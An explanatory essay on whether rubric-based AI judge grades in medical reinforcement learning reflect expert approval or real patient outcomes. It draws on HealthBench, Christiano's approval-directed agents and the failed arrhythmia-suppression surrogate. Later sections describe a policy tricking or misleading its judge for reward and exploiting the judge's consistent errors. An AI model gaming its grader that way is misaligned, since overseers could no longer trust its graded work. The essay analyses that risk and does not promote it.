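The judge's grade is mostly a form of approval passed through a model. When a judge grades a reply about warfarin and ibuprofen, it evaluates the work before any patient acts on it, so the grade fits the definition of an approval signal. It is less clear whose opinion the grade reflects, because a rubric writer and a judge stand between the reward and the principal, the person or body whose wishes the policy should serve, and each can change the opinion before it reaches the policy. In some systems a physician's opinion reaches the policy nearly unchanged, while in others the policy learns from an opinion that no person ever held.

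### Why nobody has to do the rating

A language model's grade may count as approval in Christiano's sense even though no person has approved the answer, because he never required anyone to rate in person. In his essay on Arbital, the agent, Arthur, acts on an estimate of what his overseer, Hugh, would say.

Christiano sketches how a program could get this estimate from a system that answers questions in ordinary language. The program asks the system how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. It asks this about every possible action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. A developer's instructions to an AI judge closely resemble this question, since they give the patient's message and the policy's reply and ask for a grade.

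Christiano's design also lets developers replace Hugh, the human overseer. With a question-answering system, they only need to describe a more capable overseer in words. Christiano adds that an agent could oversee its more powerful successor. So a developer who swaps GPT-4o-mini for a better judge, or uses an older model to grade a newer one, is still following the design.

Christiano's condition for this kind of delegation is that the simpler overseer approves of the replacement and can recognize which changes are improvements. For AI judges, this means somebody has to be able to tell whether a judge or rubric is any good.

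### What the definition asks of a grade

Christiano's definition requires a rating of an action. A finished reply counts as an action, since the policy could have sent a different one, and the judge rates it. But Christiano also wants Hugh to understand what Arthur is thinking, and why, because Hugh should reward driving across a risky bridge only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. A judge that sees only the finished answer can't check this. It will treat a missing ibuprofen dose the same way whether the policy left it out because of the bleeding risk or because it happened to write a short reply.

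The rating must also be one that Hugh would give after considering the action at length. With a rubric, most of that consideration happens in advance. A physician can spend an hour on four criteria, which the judge then applies in seconds. But the physician has considered only the replies they imagined. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan, cites earlier work showing that rubric grading can miss errors nobody anticipated.

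Extended reasoning may not make a judge more accurate. Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader configurations with verdicts that physicians had settled on, and report that graders did better with extended reasoning switched off. The best grader, Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B, had an F1 score (from 0 to 1) of 0.851 without extended reasoning and 0.825 or less with it. The gap is about the size of the margin of error, so this is weak evidence that reasoning harms grading. The result does suggest that the rubric writer's deliberation matters most.

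The last part of the definition is Hugh. In practice, several people and models share his role, and which ones do depends on how the developer gets the rubric.

### When experts write the rubric

HealthBench's grading criteria have the clearest human source. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that compares its design with HealthBench's, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The work took 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (2026), a paper on rubric rewards for health models. Language models wrote most of the conversations, so the physicians were usually deciding in advance what they would approve of in a reply to an invented person.

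Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative values for misleading or inaccurate content. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used the rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, found that about 30% of the criteria it applied described content to avoid. HealthBench adds up the points for every criterion met, including the negative ones, and divides by the highest possible total. It therefore subtracts points for faults, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues' formula gives credit for avoiding them.

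The warfarin rubric has a maximum of 10 points. A plain-language refusal to answer scores 2, while a plain-language reply that names the bleeding risk and then recommends a dose without caution scores 5 + 2 − 4 = 3. Most physicians would presumably prefer the refusal. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because points earned on one criterion can offset points lost on another, and HealthBench sets no minimum that a reply must reach. In *ClinConsensus*, a reply earns nothing until it meets 10 of its 30 criteria, a threshold calibrated against physicians' judgments. So the total score can fail to fully reflect what physicians approve of, even when the judge gets every verdict right.

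GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, applies HealthBench's criteria. To check its grading, HealthBench's developers collected physicians' verdicts on whether replies met 34 general criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyze these 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. GPT-4.1's macro F1, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, was 0.709. The model agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range in which physicians agreed with one another. GPT-4.1 therefore substitutes for a physician about as well as another physician would, but the check covered only the 34 general criteria, not the thousands written for individual conversations.

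Physicians who graded the same reply on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that which physician did the grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a developer could remove little of the disagreement by correcting for stricter physicians. Which criterion was graded explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, the rate was almost the same, at 13.4%. If the warfarin patient doesn't say how severe the headache is, different physicians may fill the gap differently, and the judge has no single medical opinion to pass on.

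Hisada and colleagues report that over a third of the problems they corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics rather than from translation or differences between countries. Some criteria had the wrong sign, such as one that took off 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. One rubric gave 7 points for advice to stop a medication and took off 10 for the same advice, which Hisada and colleagues attribute to several physicians writing criteria without reconciling them. A policy trained on that rubric would learn from the sum of the two scores, even though no physician held both opinions.

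*GAPS* (2025), a benchmark that generates its rubrics from clinical guidelines, criticizes HealthBench's physicians for writing and weighting criteria without explaining their priorities or linking them to medical evidence. Evidence from HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark built on clinicians' real chats, answers part of the criticism. *Position* (2026), a position paper on medical AI, checked the benchmark's 1,135 criteria against guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 criteria and contradicted 28, while another 150 concerned non-medical matters such as formatting. These counts are approximate because a language model did most of the sorting, with some manual checks.

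Most of these criteria therefore reflect the approval of the guideline committees as well as that of the physician who wrote the criteria. That brings the grade closer to Christiano's considered rating, because a committee deliberates for longer than one doctor. The criticism of the weights still stands, because a guideline can support telling a warfarin patient about bleeding without setting that warning at 5 points and plain language at 2.

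Breaking an expert's judgment into small questions seems to preserve more of it than asking a judge for an overall impression. *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates AI health assistants, compared its yes-or-no criteria with an existing method that scores replies as a whole on general principles. Agreement with a panel of six experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.431 for the existing method and 0.787 for the yes-or-no criteria.

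### When a model writes the rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics from reference answers. The human opinion closest to the grade is therefore that of whoever wrote the reference answer. That person supplied one good answer but never said which parts of it mattered most, so GPT-4o set those priorities. The developer approved of the procedure, and perhaps of a sample of rubrics.

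The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench gives some idea of how well a model can adapt grading criteria. GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and drafted new versions of the criteria for 79 consultations. Specialist physicians accepted 80.7% of its proposals, kept a direct translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians then approved 93.6% of the resulting criteria without changes.

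The model was good at replacing foreign drug names, guidelines and emergency numbers, but it tended to lengthen criteria by adding conditions. Physicians had to adjust the weights, split criteria that combined several requirements, and remove those that were redundant or clinically inappropriate. These are decisions about what matters, and they are the ones most likely to be missing from a rubric that no expert has reviewed.

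The high acceptance rate is weaker evidence about rubrics that a model writes from nothing, because GPT-5.5 started from criteria that physicians had written and was told to keep their weights. A few of its mistakes were also hard to spot. In some, it put a Japanese term into a criterion, which made the criterion look adapted even though the service it described did not exist in Japan. Independent reviewers found only 5 such leftover foreign assumptions in 1,020 criteria, but a developer who skimmed the rubrics would probably have missed them. Christiano's condition, that the overseer can recognize an improvement, is hardest to meet for errors like these.

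### When models learn from people's preferences

Developers can also train the rubric writer and the judge to reproduce choices people have already made. This is close to another version of Christiano's design, in which the agent learns what Hugh approves of from labeled examples. He was less comfortable with that version and said he would not want to use it in a high-stakes situation.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues started with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labeled as better. One prompt asked for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The better answer was "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the worse one was "I did not hear from you." The researchers showed a language model both answers and the label, and asked it to write a rubric that would explain the preference. Its rubric for this pair required an answer to put the sentence in the negative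 and preserve the original meaning. The same model then judged both answers using the rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the model picked the labeled winner. They used the results to train two small models, one to write rubrics and one to judge.

The filter tests whether the model reaches the same choice as the label, not whether the criteria are the reasons for that choice. A person might have preferred a reply about warfarin because it was reassuring, while the model might explain the preference by the reply's mention of bleeding. The rubric would still pass the filter, and the policy would learn from a reason the person never had.

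Some of the labels did not come from people either. In the scientific and medical parts of *OpenRubrics*, open models wrote the answers and two reward models ranked them. For another source of prompts, programs checked whether an answer followed the prompt's instructions, and the labels recorded the result. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write about consistency with "human labels". They acknowledge that the rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and datasets.

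For their medical test, they used a rubric writer and a judge trained on the scientific part of the data to choose between a policy's answers, then trained the policy to prefer the chosen ones. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 and 22.7 when they used two other reward models. The gain is small, and much of the approval behind it came from other reward models.

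Many of the same researchers then linked the two parts in a system called Rubric-ARM (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). They trained the rubric writer and the judge in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learned. The rubric writer produces criteria, the judge uses them to choose between two answers, and the reward is 1 if the choice matches the label and 0 if not. The judge also gets a reward for addressing each criterion in the required format.

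Rubric-ARM matched the preference labels in an average of 74.8% of comparisons on a set of benchmarks. The same base model scored 58.9% when the researchers simply prompted it to write rubrics and judge. The researchers also trained a policy on Rubric-ARM's verdicts. For each prompt, the judge compared a sampled answer with the one the policy writes by always choosing the most probable next word. The judge saw the pair in both orders, and the sampled answer earned half a point for each win. The policy's average score on tests of instruction following and general quality rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when an earlier reward model, RM-R1, was the judge.

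Rubric-ARM therefore predicts preferences better, and its predictions are useful for training. But the rubric writer gets the full reward for any criteria that lead the judge to the preferred answer, whatever the reasons for the preference. The labels record which of two answers someone or something picked, and they don't require that a person considered the choice at length. Compared with HealthBench, this system learns directly from choices between answers but loses the expert's reasons.

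### The ceiling on what approval can reward

Christiano argues that Arthur's decisions can only be as good as the weaker of Arthur and his overseer can make them. The same limit applies to a policy in training, because the reward can't favor a quality that the judge and rubric miss.

In the warfarin example, answer B met every criterion and scored 14/14. Suppose another answer, E, does everything B does and also warns that a sudden, severe headache in someone on warfarin can mean bleeding in the brain and needs emergency care. E is better, but the rubric doesn't mention emergency care, so E also scores 14/14 and training reinforces the two equally. If the judge found the longer answer less plain and withheld 2 points, training would favor B over E.

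The ceiling limits what the policy can learn from the reward but doesn't remove what it learned earlier. A policy that learned about brain bleeds from its original training text may still mention them. The ceiling also depends on how well the judge can recognize a good answer, which is a different ability from writing one. Hisada and colleagues tested several models as both judges and writers.

| Model | Score for its own answers | Agreement with physicians as a grader (F1) |
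|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.627 | 0.824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.613 | 0.850 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.574 | 0.795 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.490 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.488 | 0.851 |

The grading column shows each model's best setting. Qwen3.8-27B wrote much worse answers than Claude Opus 5.5 but graded equally well. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote the third-best answers and was the worst grader. A judge that could not have written an excellent answer can therefore still check one, at least when it has a detailed rubric. How good the grades can be depends in large part on the ability of the physicians who wrote and corrected the criteria. Similarly, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge's size mattered less when it had a rubric.

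None of this directly shows that a weak judge can improve a stronger policy. The results for Claude and Qwen3.8-27B are about grading, and Hisada and colleagues did not train a policy on the grades. *OpenRubrics* and Rubric-ARM did train policies, but their judges had about 8 billion parameters and the policy had 7 billion, so the judges were not clearly weaker. In principle, a weaker judge should help as long as it ranks answers correctly more often than not, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many updates. But a policy trained hard enough can learn to exploit consistent mistakes, which don't cancel out.

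Christiano described two ways to raise the ceiling. One was to have Hugh rate very small decisions, such as which chess moves a program should explore, rather than the final move. Hugh could think carefully about each, and the resulting system could become much smarter than he is. This isn't possible when a judge grades only finished answers. The other was to strengthen the overseer, which a developer can do with a better judge or rubric, as long as someone can tell that it is better.

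### Does a judge that checks for a sentence approve of anything?

One objection is that the judge only applies written criteria. When it marks "states the bleeding risk" as met, it has found a sentence that a search program might also have found. On this view, calling the grade approval attributes to the judge an attitude it doesn't have.

But the approval doesn't have to be the judge's. A clerk can mark an exam from a marking scheme without having any opinion of the answers, and the mark still reflects the examiner's view of what a good answer contains. Christiano's design is similar, since whatever estimates Hugh's rating doesn't have to approve of anything itself.

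Applying many of the criteria also takes more than finding a sentence in the answer. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's general criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, and by majority vote about 70% were normative. The share is uncertain because the models agreed only moderately, and individually they classed between 71% and 91% as normative. It is probably lower among criteria written for a single conversation, which often name a particular fact or dose. Even so, physicians disagree in more than a fifth of cases when they apply the general criteria, and this would not happen if applying them were only a matter of reading.

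The objection is strongest where a rubric's text conflicts with what its author would approve. Hisada and colleagues used a model to translate a chest-pain consultation and its rubric from Brazilian Portuguese into Japanese. A criterion worth 9 points still required the reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. Models wrote 54 replies to the Japanese patient, and 48 of them gave 119, the Japanese number for an ambulance. All 54 failed the criterion. After physicians adapted it for Japan, the 48 passed, and the other six still failed because they recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number. The physician who wrote the original would surely have approved of 119 for a patient in Japan, but the rubric did not account for the patient's location. A reward based on an outdated or misplaced criterion follows its wording even when its author would judge the answer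 differently.

### When the substitute and the overseer disagree

A more serious difficulty, raised by alignment researchers, is that an approval-directed agent would need a rating for every plan it considers, far more than any person could provide. The agent therefore needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and its ratings may differ from the person's in cases that are new to both. The substitute may also lack the knowledge to rate a plan. For example, even an accurate model of the overseer can't determine whether a proposed experiment is good if it is in a field of physics the overseer has never studied.

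Christiano expected approval-direction to fail gracefully, because careless ratings would lead to careless work that people would quickly notice. By the same reasoning, a sloppy medical judge should produce a sloppy medical policy, which a developer can detect and fix. Christiano allowed for an exception when the human overseer approves of actions that hide the mistake. A judge can inadvertently do the same, for example by giving high grades to confident answers that hide gaps in their reasoning.

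His argument also assumes that the agent uses the overseer's judgment while choosing what to do. Suppose Arthur considers tricking Hugh into giving a high rating. If Arthur judges the plan by estimating what Hugh would think of it now, the plan does badly, because Hugh would object to being tricked. If Arthur instead aims for the highest rating Hugh will eventually give, the plan does well whenever the trick would work. People can behave in the first way. For example, someone who takes pride in being honest and admires a friend for valuing honesty will usually reject a plan to fool that friend into thinking them honest, even if it is sure to succeed.

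In rubric training, a judge separate from the policy grades each answer after the policy has written it. A reply that misleads the judge about the warfarin patient's risk earns the same reward as an honest reply with the same grade. The training does not directly discourage the policy from earning grades in ways the physician who wrote the rubric would object to.

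## Is the judge's grade a stand-in for real outcomes?

A judge's grade could be a reasonable stand-in for real outcomes, but the evidence is thin, and most of it comes from medicine rather than writing. A grade can express approval and also predict outcomes. Physicians approve of a warning about bleeding largely because they expect it to help patients. If they are usually right, a policy that learns to earn their approval also learns to write helpful replies. Studies can test whether physicians are right, and whether the grade still predicts outcomes after a policy has trained on it.

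### What the claim requires

The judge's grade can stand in for a real outcome only if that outcome doesn't depend on the judge. For the warfarin reply, the outcome could be whether the patient takes the ibuprofen, or whether the patient has a serious bleed within a month. The grade also has to track that outcome, so that patients who read higher-graded replies tend to do better, and it has to keep tracking it after training. Training reinforces whatever raises the grade, including things that don't help the patient, so a grade that predicts outcomes well for an untrained policy may predict them badly for a trained one.

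Whether a grade is wrong depends on which kind of signal it is. Suppose patients who read answer B, which scored 14/14, bled more often than patients who read answer C, which scored 9/14, perhaps because B's clear explanation made them feel able to decide for themselves. The 14/14 is still correct as an approval signal, because B contains everything the rubric writer wanted, but it is wrong as a stand-in for the patient's outcome, and the developer should change the rubric.

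### Surrogate endpoints and Prentice's condition

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades with surrogate endpoints, which are measures that a trial uses in place of the result patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes or survival. Surrogates respond sooner than survival does, and a trial needs fewer patients to detect a change in them. In cardiac arrest research, early studies of a treatment typically target a surrogate, and the results inform larger trials that can measure survival (McCredie and Scales, 2016, *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research*).

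In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid surrogate: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The demanding part is that the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, this means

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

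Once a doctor knows the value of a patient's surrogate measure, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the doctor's estimate of the patient's outcome. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough to meet this condition, because a treatment can also affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate.

For a judge reward, Z is the policy that wrote the reply, S is the grade and T is what happens to the patient. If the grade can stand in for T, two replies with the same grade should give patients the same prospects, whichever policy wrote them. The warfarin rubric fails this test because it gives answers B and E the same score, although only E warns about bleeding in the brain.

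Hardly any short rubric could capture a reply's full effect, so in practice we need to know how much the grade misses and whether the missing part can do harm. Finding out takes studies that measure both the grade and the real outcome. Blood pressure is a trusted surrogate for stroke because many trials, of many different drugs, measured both.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved extra heartbeats, a very plausible surrogate for the risk of sudden death after a heart attack. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system and leaves it prone to extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes unless someone restores a normal one. Drugs that suppress the extra beats therefore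 seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths. US regulators approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing the assumption in 1987.

According to *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), the trial randomized only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress. Judged by that surrogate alone, the drugs worked in everyone who entered the comparison. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

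Arrhythmias killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The drugs had suppressed a minor arrhythmia while making fatal ones more common. Patients without extra heartbeats might well have been safer in general, but not when a drug had suppressed those beats. Investigators then tested a third drug against placebo in a successor trial. They stopped that trial early too, because of higher mortality and more cardiac arrests, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

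A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how a report can be accurate about the surrogate and still mislead. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* revisits the trial's figures. After six weeks, 9 of 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among patients still available for a heart recording, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent. Developers who report only that a policy's rubric score rose make the same kind of claim.

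*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors stretched the trial's result too far. Most of the trial's patients had recently had heart attacks, but guidelines extended the warning to other drugs of the same class and to other heart conditions without relevant data. Whether a surrogate works depends on the treatment and the patients, so the failure of extra heartbeats as a surrogate is weak evidence about how often judges' grades fail. It does mean that the outcome still needs to be measured even when the mechanism is convincing.

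### Graded care and patients' health in Nairobi

Some of the best evidence on graded quality and patients' health comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o during the visit. The model returns green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for a safety problem, with a suggestion. AI Consult is an AI judge that grades unfinished work, but people respond to its grades and no model is trained on them.

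*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had assigned to half of its clinicians at random. The researchers worked for Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study. Physicians who did not know about the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits, so we can check whether GPT-4o's colors matched physicians' opinions.

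| Part of the visit | Error rate when the last alert was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordering tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The color grades tracked physicians' ratings for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for ordering tests. Even for treatment, physicians judged that a third of the plans graded green contained an error. These results compare one grade with another, since the physicians also worked from the written record.

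The size of the improvement depended on who or what measured it.

| Measure | Who or what assessed it | Difference with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended with a red alert | AI Consult itself | About 20%, against 40% without it |
| Treatment errors | GPT-4.1 | 21.5% fewer |
| Treatment errors | o3, another OpenAI model | 19.1% fewer |
| Treatment errors | Physicians | 12.7% fewer |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | Patients, by telephone | 3.8%, against 4.3% without it |

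Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it, may explain why the gains were larger in the models' grades than in the physicians'. Clinicians had spent weeks responding to a language model's feedback on their notes, and a similar model then graded those notes. The gap was small for diagnosis, where errors fell by 16.0% in the physicians' grades and 16.4% in o3's.

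The models also agreed with individual physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other. On history-taking, for example, GPT-4.1's rating was within one point of a physician's in 87.0% of cases, while two physicians were that close in 77.8%. A grader can therefore match experts well on individual cases and still overstate an improvement, because a small bias toward one group's style adds up over thousands of cases. Developers usually check a reward judge by its agreement with experts on individual answers, and that check can miss such a bias.

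The measure of how patients felt fell from 4.3% to 3.8%, a relative drop of about 12%, which is close to the physicians' figure for treatment errors. But the drop was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered the call. The result is consistent with the grade tracking patients' health closely or not at all.

Patients' own reports can mislead too. Those who received medicines that a physician rated inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterward (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were reacting to whether they felt their need for medicine had been met. A reward based on patient satisfaction could therefore teach a policy to recommend unnecessary antibiotics, so whether an observed outcome is a good target depends on which outcome the developer chooses to measure.

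Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a later randomized trial of the tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had given Penda cloud credits and technical advice. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analyzed 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. A panel of family physicians decided which cases counted, so even this outcome depended partly on judgment.

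The panel's ratings were clearly better with the tool. Across the 2,000 visits it reviewed, the odds of a better rating with the tool were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes no effect. The adjustment reversed the direction probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it.

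This trial differs from the arrhythmia trial because it gave no sign that better grades came with worse health. But it could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Of 1,000 red alerts from the tool, the panel rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 195 of them. So the advice can improve without much change in the care patients receive.

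The low failure rate also helps explain why developers want a stand-in. Suppose a developer rewarded each reply according to whether treatment failed within 14 days, and could find four similar patients to act on four replies to the same prompt. If 2% of treatments fail, all four replies would get the same reward about 92% of the time (0.98 to the fourth power), and GRPO would learn nothing from the prompt. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that retrieves documents, where sparse rewards left only about 6.5% of GRPO groups with a meaningful signal. A rubric gives most replies different scores within seconds, so it is useful for training whether or not those scores track patients' health.

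### When the patient reads the answer

AI Consult's output reaches patients through clinicians, while the warfarin reply goes straight to the person who asked. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this kind of direct use with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received one of ten scenarios written by doctors and had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search.

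When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. Participants with a chatbot were also no more accurate than the control group about what to do next.

Part of the loss happened before the model answered. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations. The rest of the loss came afterward, when participants left the right suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct, so participants had to choose among them.

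The same thing could happen with the warfarin reply. The judge grades the reply against the prompt it receives, which says that the patient takes warfarin. A patient on warfarin who only asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache could get a reply that a judge would grade as excellent, take the ibuprofen and bleed. Even if the reply does give the warning, the patient still has to read it and act on it.

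Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Scores on multiple-choice medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Language models playing patients got better results than the real participants, and only weakly predicted how the participants did. This raises a concern about rubric training, because many of its medical prompts are also conversations written by models, including most of those in HealthBench.

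However, exam scores differ from rubric grades because a good rubric rewards things that exams ignore, such as asking for missing information. The participants were not ill, so the study measured decisions about invented cases. The models are also about two years old, and a newer one might ask the patient what else they take. To find out whether rubric grades predict what patients do, researchers would have to grade the replies in a study like this one and compare the grades with the participants' decisions.

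### What is the outcome of a story?

A patient on warfarin either bleeds or doesn't, whatever anyone thinks of the reply, but a short story has no result that is independent of opinion. Readers may finish it, vote for it, buy the book or remember it a year later, and all of these depend on what they think of it. Silver and Sutton would probably count a reader's report as a grounded reward, like the report on the cake, but it is also a judgment of the work. In writing, the consequence a developer can observe is largely other people's approval, which a judge can at most predict.

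The developer has to decide whose choices the judge should predict before anyone can test the prediction. Teenagers on a fan-fiction site, a magazine editor and a prize jury may choose different stories, and a judge that predicts one group's choices may fail with another's. After that decision, testing is much easier than in medicine. Readers can compare two stories in an hour, and every comparison gives a result, whereas only about 2 in 100 patients in the Nairobi trial had a treatment failure. The developer could check how often the judge prefers the story that readers prefer, train a policy on the judge, and repeat the check with the trained policy's stories. If agreement fell, the grade would be a worse predictor of readers' choices after training.

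Current rubric research offers only indirect evidence on whether a judge's grade can stand in for real outcomes. Rubric-ARM matched preference labels well above chance, which suggests that a judge can predict choices between answers fairly well. But the labels covered general prompts, and agreement with existing labels cannot show whether the judge would still match preferences after a model was trained on its grades.

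There is also reason to expect rubrics to predict readers' choices less well than they predict physicians' ratings. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) says its rubric method is the wrong tool when the target behavior is "genuinely holistic". A weighted sum assumes that each feature adds the same amount whatever else the answer contains. That is roughly true of a bleeding warning and a referral to the prescriber in a medical answer. In a story, a surprise ending can be the best part or ruin everything before it, depending on whether the reader believes the characters would act that way. A rubric with 3 points for surprise and 3 for believable characters gives 3 points to both a quiet, believable story and one with an absurd twist. A judge that reads the rubric and then gives a single overall rating could avoid this, but its rating depends more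 on its own taste.

### Judges with a reference answer

A judge reward comes closer to an outcome signal when the judge can check the answer against something, such as a reference answer. Giving the judge a reference answer brought the largest single improvement when Gunjal and colleagues compared rewards on HealthBench.

How much a match with the reference answer reflects real outcomes depends on where that answer came from. Suppose a patient on warfarin went to hospital with a headache and a scan found bleeding in the brain. If the reference answer comes from that patient's record, it reports what happened. A policy that learns to match such answers learns from observed consequences, although they are consequences of the illness and not of the policy's own replies. If a physician wrote the reference answer from general knowledge, the policy learns to give answers that physician would approve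 of.

Reference answers are also useful for checking a policy that was trained on something else. *Expert-Guided Rubrics* argues that a rubric's score is certain to rise during training, so the rise alone doesn't show whether the policy improved. The study therefore had two other judges rate the trained policy's answers from 1 to 10, with a reference answer but without the rubric. One judge came from a different model family than the training judge, to make shared biases less likely. The trained policy improved on all three of the study's independent measures. This is better evidence than a rising rubric score, but it still depends partly on language models' ratings.

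A judge can misapply even a precise criterion if it has nothing to check the answer against. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a judge that marked a criterion about location as met, and so gave the policy credit for an action it had never performed. To address this, it has the judge score each criterion separately for whether the answer satisfies it, how much of the requirement it covers, and whether there is evidence for it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) goes further and lets the judge run up to three short programs per answer. If the judge cannot find enough evidence that an answer has a required property, it marks the property as missing. For criteria that a program can test, such as a word limit or a calculation, the verdict then depends mostly on the program's output, but a program can't help decide whether a patient would understand a sentence.

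### Judges that hold the source document

Bhattarai and colleagues had a judge grade answers using a source the policy never sees. They started with about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from the US Department of Energy's archive. GPT-OSS-120B turned passages from these documents into questions, each with 5 to 10 weighted grading criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered without the passage, and the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, graded the answer using both the passage and the criteria. They compare the judge to "an examiner with an answer key". Because the policy cannot copy from the passage, it can earn points only with what it has already learned or can work out.

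| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score on new questions | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (harder math) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (science, multiple choice) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (its harder subset) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The rubric score rose by almost 46 points, while scores on the four tests with answer keys rose by an average of about 5. Those tests cover different material, so the rubric gain could still be real. But the same judge graded the policy in training and on the new test questions. Bhattarai and colleagues say the rubric score therefore cannot rule out that the policy learned to exploit that judge, and they had not yet compared the judge's grades with those of people or another judge.

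The gains on outside benchmarks are modest, but they are evidence that the policy learned something beyond the judge's preferences. GPQA questions have four options, and the untrained model did no better than guessing. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the policy went from 48 correct answers to 64. The researchers ran the training once and give no margins of error. They also trained a comparison model to imitate answers from the same documents, but did not test it on the outside benchmarks, so the gains may come partly from practice on scientific questions rather than from the rubric reward.

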